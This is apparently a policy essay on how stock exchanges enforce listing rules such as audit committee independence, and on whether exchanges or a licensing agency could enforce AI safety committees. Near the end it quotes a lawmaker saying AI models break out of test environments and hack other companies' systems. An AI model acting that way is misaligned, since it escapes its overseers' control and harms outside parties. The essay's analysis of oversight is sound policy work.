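The best argument for delisting is that it protects investors in other companies. If an exchange never delisted anyone, managers elsewhere would have less reason to comply, and investors would have less reason to trust any listed company's audit committee. But the delisted company's shareholders lose money for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. That can be justified if delistings are very rare, and it is a good reason to give companies a real chance to comply first.

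If the SEC fined the company instead, its shareholders would still lose money. Fines on the directors or executives responsible would be better targeted, but the SEC would have to investigate each case and show who was at fault, work that Congress avoided by using the exchanges.

An exchange could also refuse to list the company's new shares until the company complied. This would make it harder for managers to raise money or pay for acquisitions with stock, while existing shareholders could still sell. It would be a sensible intermediate penalty for a company that has missed its deadline, though it would have little effect on one with no plans to issue shares.

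### Faster removal for very small companies

In January 2026, Nasdaq proposed to delist companies much more quickly if their listed securities were worth less than $5 million in total for 30 consecutive business days. These companies would get no cure period. They could still ask for a hearing, but Nasdaq would suspend their shares first. According to Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Testifies Before Congressional Oversight Committees* (2026), Nasdaq thought that such a low value usually reflected lasting business problems, and that it was hard to maintain fair and orderly trading in these shares.

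Nasdaq withdrew an earlier version of the plan in 2025, according to an SEC order. That version would have sped up delisting for companies that broke certain financial standards and were worth less than $5 million for ten business days.

The SEC approved the new proposal on July 22, 2026. According to Honigman's *SEC Approves New $5 Million Market Value of Listed Securities Requirement*, the SEC cited figures showing that about 65 percent of the companies that would have failed the test in the past were still below $5 million 180 days later. Those figures support Nasdaq's view that waiting usually doesn't help. But about a third of the companies did get back above $5 million within six months, and the new rule would have removed their shares from the exchange before they could.

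Life Science Leader's *Nasdaq's New MVLS Rule* explains why this worries small drug developers. A company with no sales can lose half its value in a day after a disappointing trial, then regain it if the next result is good. Under the ordinary rules it might keep trading on Nasdaq while it waited for that result, but under the new one it would have to try to raise money for the trial after losing its listing.

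A week after the approval, on July 29, the Small Public Company Coalition and a company called Cemtrex gave notice that they would ask the full Commission to review it, which automatically put the rule on hold, according to Goodwin's *SEC Stay Puts Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Listing Standard on Hold* (2026). Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Nasdaq’s $5 Million MVLS Rule Automatically Stayed After Petitions for SEC Review* (2026) pointed out in early August that the Commission itself had not decided to stop the rule and had not yet ruled on the merits. Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard* noted that the dispute could go on to a federal appeals court, which might extend the delay.

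The NYSE had more success with a narrower change. In August 2026, the SEC let it raise the share price below which it immediately starts delisting a company, even during a cure period. The threshold had been 10 cents, according to *NYSE Rule Amendments Revise Stock Price Continued Listing Criteria* (2026).

Exchanges are therefore becoming stricter about very low share prices and market values, while a company that loses an audit committee member can still have up to a year to replace them. The difference is partly justified, because a company can usually appoint a director if it makes the effort, so extra time is more likely to fix a vacancy than a market value below $5 million, which the company can't directly control. That argument is much weaker once the company has used its full cure period without finding anyone. Nasdaq could suspend the company's shares during the hearing, as it wanted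 to do with very small companies, but its current rules normally let the company keep trading until the panel decides.

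## Who makes the exchanges enforce their rules

An exchange that delists a company over its audit committee loses that company's annual fee, which matters little to Nasdaq or the NYSE. The bigger risk is that other companies choosing where to list will prefer an exchange that gives them more time to comply. Managers have a large say in that choice, and an audit committee exists partly to watch the managers.

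### Competition for listings

Scholars have argued since the 1980s about whether competition makes exchanges better or worse regulators. Daniel Fischel's *Organized Exchanges and the Regulation of Dual Class Common Stock* (1987) argues that it makes them better. An exchange makes money when people trade, and investors pay less for shares if the rules protect them poorly, so an exchange that tolerates bad governance should lose business. Paul Mahoney's *The Exchange as Regulator* (1997) supports this view with the example of the NYSE, which made companies disclose their finances before 1934, even though no federal law required it to.

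Jeffrey Gordon's *Ties That Bond* (1988) was more pessimistic. He argued that the NYSE's old rule of one vote per share was valuable because companies could not easily get out of it, so investors could rely on keeping their votes. Competition from Nasdaq and the American Stock Exchange (Amex) put pressure on the NYSE to drop the rule. The NYSE's retreat over General Motors fits this account well.

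John Coffee thought in *Racing Towards the Top?* (2002) that exchanges might specialize, with strict ones attracting companies that wanted to reassure investors and lenient ones taking the rest. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, which the SEC registered in 2019, is a small test of whether a strict exchange can attract companies. It requires them to adopt policies on matters such as long-term strategy and executive pay. Its first two listings were the software companies Asana and Twilio in 2021, and both also stayed on the NYSE. Few companies seem willing to choose an exchange for its strictness alone.

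Nasdaq's plan to remove companies worth less than $5 million gives some support to the optimists. Thomson Reuters described an analysis in which 983 companies would have failed the test over the sample period, and 497 of them were never delisted in that time. Nasdaq was proposing to give up many paying customers, which is hard to explain if it cared only about fees. But a stricter rule could also drive away other companies. A guest column in Life Science Leader observed that companies used to choose an exchange once and rarely reconsider, and argued that the new rule gives the boards of small drug developers a reason to keep reviewing the choice.

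An exchange's concern for its reputation probably works best for problems that investors can see. It gives the exchange more reason to remove penny stocks, which make it look bad every day they are listed, than to search for hidden conflicts on audit committees. If a committee member secretly receives a consulting fee, the exchange's reputation doesn't suffer until there is a scandal, and even then most people will blame the company and its auditor.

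The federal minimum limits what an exchange can offer to win a listing. Above that minimum, leniency can spread, because once the SEC has let one exchange relax a standard, it has little basis for refusing a competitor. When the SEC approved Nasdaq's phase-in changes in 2024, it described them in its Federal Register order as similar to changes it had already approved for another exchange.

New exchanges add to the pressure. On September 30, 2025, the SEC approved the registration of the Dallas-based Texas Stock Exchange. Its backers include the asset manager BlackRock and the trading firm Citadel Securities. When the founders announced the project in 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that they wanted it to be friendlier to chief executives and to attract companies unhappy with the cost of complying with Nasdaq and NYSE rules. The NYSE responded by moving its small Chicago exchange to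 Dallas and renaming it NYSE Texas.

Rule 10A-3 applies to both Texas exchanges, but they could still ask the SEC to approve weaker versions of the requirements that the NYSE and Nasdaq added on their own, such as the three-year ban on former employees. Each delisting also hurts a new exchange more. An exchange with ten listed companies would lose a tenth of its listings by removing one, a much larger share than Nasdaq would lose.

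### The SEC's powers over an exchange

The SEC approves an exchange's rules and can penalize the exchange. It can also inspect the exchange's records whenever it thinks this is necessary, according to *Securities Markets* (2004), a review by GAO, the agency that audits federal programs for Congress. SEC inspectors generally look at a whole program, such as listings, to see whether the exchange's procedures are adequate and whether its staff follow them.

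Section 19(g)(1) of the Exchange Act requires an exchange to comply with the Act, the SEC's rules and the exchange's own rules, and to enforce them against its members unless it has a reasonable justification or excuse for not doing so. Listed companies are not members, so the duty to enforce doesn't cover them, and the SEC has to rely on the exchange's duty to comply.

That is usually enough, because many rules, including Rule 10A-3, impose duties on the exchange itself. If Nasdaq learned that a company was paying a committee member's wife as a consultant, and let him stay on the committee past the deadline for correcting the problem, Nasdaq itself would be breaking an SEC rule. The SEC would have a much weaker case if Nasdaq had never found out about the payments, since neither section 19(g) nor Rule 10A-3 specifies how hard an exchange has to look.

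The SEC can suspend an exchange's registration for up to a year or revoke it, but these harshest penalties are difficult to use because closing Nasdaq, for example, would hurt thousands of companies and their shareholders. Exchanges face the same problem on a much smaller scale, since delisting a company hurts its shareholders. The SEC can also censure an exchange or restrict its activities, and in practice it often settles for a fine and a promise to improve.

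Even fines for poor regulation are fairly new. The SEC said it first fined an exchange for failures in its regulatory oversight in 2013, when the Chicago Board Options Exchange paid $6 million for failing to investigate a member firm's short selling properly and then interfering with the SEC's own investigation of the firm. That year Nasdaq paid $10 million over its handling of Facebook's IPO, when its systems failed. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC Charges NASDAQ for Facebook IPO* (2013) described the settlement as the largest ever against an exchange.

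### What inspectors found before the new standards

The SEC had found serious weaknesses in listing programs before the audit committee standards of 2003 took effect. The SEC's chairman said that a third of Amex's new listings did not meet the exchange's own standards, according to GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2001). Amex treated those standards as guidelines it could set aside. After an SEC inspection, Amex made them binding and set firm deadlines for companies that fell short.

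The 2004 review describes similar problems at other markets. At one, SEC inspectors found that staff had postponed delistings too often or started them late, and that one company had stayed listed for about two years while violating the standards. At another, two companies had stayed listed for at least three years.

The inspectors worried that investors didn't know about these violations. At the time, an NYSE company had 45 days after a deficiency notice to issue a press release, and a Nasdaq company whose share price was too low could have up to two years. The SEC wanted each market to put a warning mark next to the company's ticker symbol early in the process and keep it there.

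Nasdaq already had such a mark for its smaller companies, but only for those that had gone before a hearings panel and received more time. Its officials told GAO that marking companies in its main tier as well would have put Nasdaq at a competitive disadvantage to the NYSE, which had no mark until 2003. This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken enforcement, because it comes from the exchange itself.

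The NYSE started sending a warning signal with its price data in July 2003, but it let data companies decide whether to show the signal to investors. GAO contacted five companies that supplied prices over the internet, and none planned to show it. SEC officials suggested that the NYSE use its contracts to require data companies to show the signal. The exchange called this impractical, partly because the data companies were its customers.

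The SEC was sometimes lenient too. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it let Nasdaq stop enforcing its minimum share price for three months. Nasdaq estimated that this helped at least 509 companies, about 11 percent of those on its market. A short pause during a crisis was defensible, but the SEC later let Nasdaq extend the time its smaller companies had to correct a low share price to as much as two years, long after the emergency had passed.

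Inspections did produce improvements. By 2003, the SEC's inspectors had found that Nasdaq and the NYSE were generally following their own procedures, and that the NYSE had become better at spotting companies that violated its standards. GAO thought the inspectors could do more, since they did not routinely read the exchanges' internal reviews of their listing programs. The inspectors feared that exchange employees would speak less openly to internal reviewers if the SEC would see the results. Inspectors at the Treasury and the futures market regulator routinely read such reports.

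The review made 12 recommendations. One was that the SEC promptly inspect how the exchanges were enforcing the new governance standards, which would soon include the audit committee requirements. The SEC generally agreed with the recommendations.

### Nasdaq's settlement in 2026

On December 4, 2026, the SEC announced that Nasdaq would pay $8 million to settle a charge that it had violated section 19(g)(1). The case concerned IPOs by microcaps (companies with very low market values), not audit committees, but it shows the SEC challenging an exchange over how it applied its own listing rules.

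Between January 1, 2024, and December 12, 2025, Nasdaq approved all 55 applications it had identified as having a "high" possibility of volatile trading soon after the IPO (Tommy, 2026, *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Microcap IPO Listing Rules*). Of those companies, 51 completed their offerings. Some of their shares traded erratically soon afterward, and others did so within a year.

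Nasdaq also had information about potentially concerning activity by certain brokers and customer accounts. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US brokers, had information that might link investors who received shares in microcap offerings to allegations of market manipulation. The SEC found that Nasdaq had not relied on such information as a possible reason to refuse a listing.

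Prentice, Heavey and Jackson (2026) reported for Reuters that SEC Chair Paul Atkins called exchanges "gatekeepers in our system" and said they must follow their own rules. Nasdaq said it had not admitted wrongdoing and that the SEC had not established misconduct in connection with any of the companies. It said the settlement reflected a disagreement about how much discretion one of its rules gave the exchange.

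Nasdaq Rule 5101 lets Nasdaq refuse a company that meets all the specific listing standards if, in Nasdaq's opinion, an event or circumstance makes the listing "inadvisable or unwarranted." This wording seems broad enough to cover a serious risk of manipulation, whoever is behind it.

Nasdaq read them more narrowly. In a filing that the SEC published in December 2025, Nasdaq said the rule covered companies that had committed misconduct or had ties to someone with a record of it. Nasdaq did not think it could turn a company away because strangers might manipulate the shares. It also pointed out that the SEC has to overturn a refusal that does not fit the exchange's rules.

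The same filing gave Nasdaq explicit power to refuse companies whose shares seemed vulnerable to manipulation. It can now consider, for example:

- whether the company's advisers worked on earlier offerings that led to suspicious trading;
- whether a few investors are likely to end up with most of the available shares;
- whether foreign law would make it hard for US shareholders or regulators to act against the company.

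Nasdaq submitted the filing on December 12, 2025, the last day of the period in the SEC's case. The new rule took effect immediately, although the SEC could have suspended it until February 10, 2026, as Dechert's *New Listing Rule Gives Nasdaq Authority to Deny Initial Listings* (2026) explains. By then the SEC had temporarily suspended trading in at least 11 companies over possible manipulation, most of them listed for less than a year. In June 2026, the SEC also allowed Nasdaq to delist a security after such a trading suspension, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026).

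Nasdaq had some reason to be cautious. When the SEC approved an earlier version of Rule 5101 in 1994, some objected that unlimited discretion could let Nasdaq exclude companies for reasons unrelated to running its market. But Nasdaq's argument would be more convincing if it had refused even one of the 55 companies and let the SEC decide whether it had gone too far. It could also have asked for clearer authority much sooner.

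The penalty comes to about $157,000 for each completed IPO, and the total is less than Nasdaq paid 13 years earlier over Facebook's IPO. That is unlikely to matter much to a company of Nasdaq's size, though the publicity may have more effect.

The SEC would have an easier legal argument in an audit committee case, because Rule 10A-3 doesn't let an exchange decide whether a conflicted member is acceptable. But it could still have trouble finding the violation. Nasdaq might have been able to defend any one of the 55 approvals, and the problem became obvious only when someone looked at them together. The SEC would likewise have to go through many files to discover that an exchange was accepting weak excuses from companies with incomplete committees. It seems the SEC has never publicly penalized an exchange for failing to enforce the audit committee rule.

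### Why investors can't sue the exchange

Investors who lose money because an exchange didn't enforce its listing rules generally can't recover it from the exchange. In *Walck v. American Stock Exchange* (1982), a federal appeals court held that an investor could not seek damages from an exchange for failing to enforce its own rules. Congress had made the SEC responsible for supervising exchanges. Sarbanes-Oxley's section on audit committees did not create a right to sue either.

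Exchanges also have immunity for what they do as regulators. Sparta Surgical, a medical products company, sued the National Association of Securities Dealers after the association delisted its shares from Nasdaq and halted trading in them during a public offering. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the association in 1998. It held that the immunity applied even if the association had behaved badly, as long as it was acting as a regulator.

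Courts grant exchanges immunity because an exchange does work the SEC would otherwise do, and nobody could sue the SEC for damages over that work. Immunity makes it easier for an exchange to delist a company that can afford good lawyers, but it also protects an exchange that fails to act when it should.

The protection does not extend to an exchange's ordinary business. Steven Weissman, an investor who lost his money when WorldCom collapsed, sued Nasdaq, alleging that its advertisements had promoted the stock. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that Nasdaq had no immunity for the advertisements because they served its own commercial interests. Nasdaq would probably still have been immune from a claim that it failed to supervise WorldCom's listing.

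### The director who hid a friendship

The SEC can act without waiting for an exchange if a company gives its shareholders false information about a director's independence. In September 2024 it brought a case against James Craigie, a former chief executive of Church & Dwight, which makes Arm & Hammer baking soda. Craigie was still on the board, and the company had told shareholders that he was independent.

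According to the SEC, Craigie was close friends with one of the company's executives and had spent more than $100,000 on vacations for the executive and the executive's spouse. He hid the friendship from the board and told the executive to do the same. While the board was looking for a new chief executive, Craigie gave his friend confidential information about the search. He settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $175,000 and accepted a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director of a public company.

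The NYSE could have done little about this, because it leaves such judgments to the board, and Craigie's board didn't know about the friendship. The SEC had the power to investigate, and it could punish Craigie without delisting the company or fining its shareholders.

This kind of case can support the exchanges' work but can't replace it. The SEC charged Craigie under its rules on what shareholders must be told before they vote, so the violation was the misleading statement about his independence. If a company admitted that an audit committee member was not independent, its statement would be true, and it would still be up to the exchange to enforce the independence requirement.

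### How much power a private regulator can have

Exchanges and FINRA are private bodies, and the Constitution limits the government power that Congress can give them. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (November 2024), the federal appeals court in Washington applied that limit to FINRA's power to expel a broker.

FINRA ordered Alpine, a Utah brokerage firm, to stop certain practices after finding that it had charged customers improper fees. FINRA later accused the firm of violating the order thousands of times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Federal law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so expulsion would have put Alpine out of business. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed the decision.

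Judge Patricia Millett, writing for a divided court, held that Alpine was likely to win its argument that this gave a private body too much power. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to request a review had passed, but it let FINRA continue the proceeding. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped the proceeding too. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

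Later that month, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a private company's role in helping run a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Court allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission, a government agency, makes the final decision. The Court then told lower courts to reconsider several challenges to a private authority that regulates horse racing. The Fifth Circuit had ruled that this authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional, while two other appeals courts had upheld them.

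A delisted company could try to use *Alpine*, since its shares normally stop trading before any government official has looked at the case.

The company would have a weaker argument than Alpine did, however, because it can stay in business after a delisting. Judge Williams also reasoned in *Business Roundtable* that an exchange does not use governmental power when it delists a company. That reasoning applies less easily to audit committee rules, because Congress and the SEC now order exchanges to delist companies that don't comply. But the SEC wrote the basic requirements itself, which leaves the exchange much less to decide.

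The danger would be greater for a private gatekeeper whose decision could shut down a company. Given *Alpine*, Congress would be wise to let a government agency review that decision before it took effect. This would slow enforcement unless the agency had enough staff to decide urgent cases quickly.

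## What a gatekeeper for AI developers would have to do

Suppose Congress required every frontier AI developer to have a safety committee of directors, independent of management, who decide whether the company can release a new model. Someone would have to step in when a developer left a committee seat empty or released a model without the committee's approval. A gatekeeper could do this if it controlled something the developer could not do without.

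Some developers already have committees like this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a board committee on safety and risk, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). But under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessments are adequate and whether its release plans can go ahead. The full board has to approve only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks other companies' AI already poses. In that case, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who elect most of the directors, must also approve.

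OpenAI's committee has more power on paper. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in an October 2025 agreement that set the California attorney general's conditions for not objecting to the company's restructuring. The attorney general acted as a gatekeeper, and had the most leverage before the restructuring went through. To keep a committee working for years, a gatekeeper needs to control something the developer continues to need.

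Employees and investors may also force a board to reverse a decision it had the formal power to make. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the board fired him because of a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, but a safety committee that blocked an important release could face the same pressure.

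### Six tests

Judging by how exchanges enforce the audit committee requirements, a gatekeeper for safety committees should pass six tests:

1. The developer needs what the gatekeeper controls and can't easily get it elsewhere. A company that is about to lose its listing over its share price has little reason to fill an audit committee seat.
2. The gatekeeper can check whether the developer complies. An exchange soon notices an empty seat but may never learn of a secret consulting fee.
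3. The gatekeeper has penalties of different sizes. Nasdaq has nothing between publicity and delisting for a breach of the independence tests.
4. Someone supervises the gatekeeper. SEC inspectors found exchanges postponing delistings for years.
5. Refusing access does little harm to other people. Delisting hurts shareholders who may have known nothing about the violation.
6. The gatekeeper can act quickly enough for the danger. A company can spend a year or more with an incomplete audit committee and stay on Nasdaq.

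Several of these tests have a basis in legal theory. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. He thought such liability worked only if the gatekeeper would reliably stop the misconduct, whatever other options the wrongdoer had, and could detect it at reasonable cost. Those conditions correspond roughly to the first two tests.

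John Coffee uses the word "gatekeeper" more narrowly, for professionals such as auditors who stake their reputations on verifying something for investors. Concern for reputation did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the most spectacular financial scandals of that period according to *Gatekeeper Failures*, Fox's review of Coffee's 2006 book. One known weakness is that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) adds that they may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing.

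These weaknesses are the reason for the fourth test. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that enforcers should give a company credit for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to work in the open. The same argument would apply to a firm that an AI developer pays to test its models. Courts have mostly protected exchanges from liability to investors, so the SEC's supervision has to hold them accountable instead.

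### A simple model of compliance

A developer that cares only about money will comply with a requirement if

p × q × V > C

Here p is the chance that the gatekeeper detects a violation, q is the chance that it acts on what it finds, V is what the access is worth to the developer, and C is the cost of complying. V equals what the developer would lose by switching to the best substitute, so it is small if a good substitute exists.

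For a safety committee, the main cost of complying is the money the developer loses when the committee delays a release. In these invented examples, it is $200 million:

| Situation | Chance of detection | Chance of action | Value of access | Expected loss | Does the developer comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper willing to act | 50% | 90% | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | Yes |
| Gatekeeper unwilling to act | 50% | 1% | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
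| Smaller penalty, gatekeeper willing to act | 50% | 90% | $500 million | $225 million | Yes |
| Well-hidden violation | 2% | 90% | $10 billion | $180 million | No |

The unwilling gatekeeper could take away $10 billion, but the developer still saves money by breaking the rule. Better detection alone would not fix this, because even if the gatekeeper caught every violation, the developer's expected loss would be only $100 million. With a 50 percent chance of detection, the developer would have to believe the gatekeeper was more than 4 percent likely to act on a violation it caught to be deterred. A $500 million penalty would deter the developer more effectively if the gatekeeper were willing to impose it.

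The model also helps explain why companies fill their audit committee seats even though exchanges rarely delist anyone over them. If filling a seat costs $1 million and the exchange is certain to notice a vacancy, a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion is more than enough reason to fill it. The threat is a weaker reason to let the committee overrule management, because doing so can cost far more and an outsider is much less likely to notice if it never happens.

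The model makes an important simplification by treating the size of the penalty and the gatekeeper's willingness to use it as separate. A gatekeeper will probably hesitate more as the penalty grows, especially if it would also hurt other people. Managers also make the company's decision but bear only part of its losses.

### Which AI developers an exchange could reach

Exchanges have more power over AI developers than they did a year ago. SpaceX, the rocket company that bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, listed on June 12 and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Anthropic followed in November. Both chose Nasdaq, where Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are also listed. A safety committee standard at Nasdaq alone would therefore cover most of the large American developers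 that have gone public.

Rule 10A-3 already applies to at least one AI developer, Anthropic, whose registration statement the SEC declared effective on November 18, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). If the company uses the phase-in period for new listings, a majority of its audit committee must be independent by February 16, 2027, and the whole committee by November 18, 2027. Nasdaq's three-member minimum applies in full on November 19, 2027.

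The founders of both Anthropic and SpaceX have unusual control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. A company of the seven co-founders holds that share. Elon Musk had 85.1 percent of the voting power at SpaceX before the offering, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from an association of pension funds and other large investors.

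Nasdaq treats both as controlled companies. SpaceX said it would use the resulting exemptions to go without a majority-independent board or fully independent committees for nominating directors and setting executives' pay. Rule 10A-3 doesn't let it do the same with its audit committee.

A safety committee standard would also need to cover controlled companies. If Nasdaq wrote the standard and gave these companies their usual exemption, the standard would not bind the developers whose founders have the most power to ignore a committee. Congress could prevent this by writing the requirement into a statute without the exemption.

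### Why the audit committee is not enough

An audit committee has no say over whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer's staff skip a test of whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The complaint procedures in eCFR's text of the rule cover accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, so an employee has no right to use them to report the skipped test. The committee can hire advisers, but only to carry out its own duties. Even if it learns of the skipped test, the rule does not let it delay the release.

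The audit committee could have to deal with the matter if it affected the company's accounts, for example because a lawsuit was likely. If the company had falsely told investors that it ran the test, the SEC could also bring a case. In June 2026, an investor group complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing had left out the departure of many of xAI's co-founders. But a company that honestly warns investors that its model is dangerous has met its duty to disclose, and can then release the model.

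Congress could adapt the five audit committee requirements fairly directly. The committee would decide on releases instead of overseeing the auditor, and would choose the outside experts who test the models. It would give employees a confidential way to raise safety concerns and could hire its own advisers. The company would have to fund all this, including the computing time for the tests.

The independence test would need more thought. Rule 10A-3 lets directors own a lot of stock as long as they don't control the company, which makes sense for accounting because shareholders want honest accounts. Shareholders' interests are a less reliable guide to safety. If a risky release brings in billions of dollars and most of any harm falls on the public, a director with $50 million of stock has a reason to approve it. Anthropic intends its trustees to have no financial stake in the company, which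 would be a better model for a safety committee than the SEC's test.

Nasdaq could also propose a standard without waiting for Congress, if it could tie the standard to the purposes of the Exchange Act. But it would be asking more of its largest new customers than the NYSE does. Congress could avoid this by ordering every exchange to adopt a standard.

### Would the threat of delisting work?

An exchange has the most to offer a developer before it lists. Delisting Anthropic now, for example, would not take back the money investors paid in its IPO. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, worth about $93.5 billion, by the time the offering closed on November 20, and that nearly all of the shares came from the company itself. The offering had already broken SpaceX's IPO record at $81.3 billion, before the underwriters took up their option on extra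 shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The company will probably want more money, however. Its filing disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the offering. An exchange's threat to refuse to list its new shares until it complied would therefore be useful.

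But developers can also raise large sums privately. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. That is nearly as much as SpaceX raised by listing. The access to public investors that an exchange controls is therefore valuable but replaceable, at least while investors are enthusiastic about AI.

Exchanges would do worse at preventing harm to others. If delisting cut the value of a $965 billion company by 1 percent, shareholders would lose almost $10 billion, and many of them would be ordinary savers. Nasdaq approved all 55 small offerings in the SEC's recent case despite its own warnings about them. It seems unlikely to expel the company behind the largest IPO in history over one empty committee seat. If Anthropic's managers thought the same, Nasdaq would be the unwilling gatekeeper in the model.

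Nasdaq's staff could count the members of a safety committee, read its charter and check the directors' financial ties, as they do for audit committees. But they have no experience judging whether the committee saw the right test results or understood them. With audit committees, they can rely on an outside auditor who has examined the accounts under established standards. Model testing has no equally settled standards, and the SEC, which supervises Nasdaq, has no particular expertise in it.

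Even after a delisting, the company could keep selling the model and release a more dangerous one, and it would no longer have to follow the exchange's safety committee standard.

Exchanges have two advantages. They already have contracts with these companies and a procedure for enforcing them, and they are independent of the company's internal politics. Outsiders would have trouble enforcing Anthropic's trust agreement, for example. Sharma explains that outside shareholders must hold at least 10 percent of a defined group of voting shares for a year before they can sue over it, and must keep that stake until the case ends. Few investors own that much of such a large company. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. The founders could not amend a Nasdaq rule in the same way.

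### Developers that stay private

A listing standard doesn't apply to a developer that hasn't listed, such as OpenAI. Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). By December it had moved its expected offering to the first half of 2027 and was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

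OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion, but investors were less interested than it expected. Private money therefore has limits, and a developer may eventually need to raise money on the stock market, though it could release many models before then.

A strict safety committee standard could also make the problem worse by giving developers another reason to stay private. A private company that expected the committee to cost it $200 million in delays would weigh that against the benefits of listing. Most companies would probably still list if they needed tens of billions of dollars. But those that stayed private might be the ones that most disliked having a committee with real power, and the public would most want those companies to have one.

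### How long could a seat stay empty?

Nasdaq gives a company at least 180 days to fill a single vacancy on its audit committee. That would be a long time for a safety committee to have an empty seat. If Anthropic had been under such a rule in 2025, and one of three committee members had resigned on August 1, the company would have had until at least January 28, 2026, to find a replacement. In those 180 days it released four models: Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, Sonnet 4.5 on September 29, Haiku 4.5 on October 15 and Opus 4.5 on November 24.

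The frequent releases have continued. By late October 2026, the company's models also included Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, according to Mowshowitz.

Two members can still review a release, just as two audit committee members can still question an auditor. But an audit committee follows a schedule of quarterly and annual reports, and a company can correct and reissue inaccurate accounts. A developer can withdraw a model from its own service, but it can't undo harm that users have already done with it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it can't withdraw the model at all.

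The alternative is to halt releases until someone fills the seat. The effect on Anthropic in this example would have depended on how quickly it found a new member:

| Rule | Effect on the four models |
|---|---|
| 180-day grace period | All four come out on time, with a seat empty if the company uses the full period |
| Halt, seat filled after 60 days | Opus 4.1 waits 56 days and Sonnet 4.5 waits one day; the others are on time |
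| Halt, seat filled after 180 days | Opus 4.1 waits 176 days, and even Opus 4.5 waits 65 |

A halt gives the company a strong reason to recruit quickly, and it mostly penalizes the company rather than limiting its shareholders' ability to sell. The company would still earn money from its existing models in the meantime. Sharma suggests that before boards approve a launch, they ask the chief financial officer to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay. A company that had done this and kept enough cash in reserve could survive a vacancy without much trouble.

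An absolute halt would also cause problems, however. A committee member could block a release just by resigning, even if the other two supported it. The company might appoint the first person willing to serve. A halt could also delay an update that fixed a dangerous flaw in an existing model, so the rule would need an exception for safety fixes.

A better rule would let the remaining members approve releases for 30 days, but only unanimously, and then halt releases until the committee was complete. In the 2025 example, the two remaining members could have approved Opus 4.1 on August 5. The company would have had until September 29, almost two months after the resignation, to fill the seat without delaying Sonnet 4.5. Choosing substitutes in advance would make such a delay unlikely.

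If two members left at the same time, or one lost their independence, the halt should start immediately. Nasdaq lets an audit committee member who is no longer independent keep voting for up to a year. That grace period would be hard to justify for someone deciding whether a dangerous model goes on sale.

Nasdaq could write this rule into its listing standards but could enforce it only through the company's listing. If Anthropic released a model during a halt, Nasdaq could suspend trading in the shares, but customers could keep using the model. To stop the release, a gatekeeper would need legal power to block it or control of something the developer needs to train or sell the model.

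## Licensing as the enforcement point

Congress could make it illegal to train or release a frontier model without a license, which would give the licensing agency legal power to stop a release. The agency would license only developers with a proper safety committee, and it could suspend a license if the committee stopped doing its job. The requirement would apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not they had listed their shares.

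In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licenses. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) said governments would need safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to make them comply. It described licensing as a strong form of enforcement that only the riskiest activities justified. States have since adopted the milder parts of this program. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

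### How a license could carry a committee condition

An agency could license training, release or both. Licensing training matters because a model can do damage before its release. Representative Sara Jacobs complained in November 2026 that AI companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

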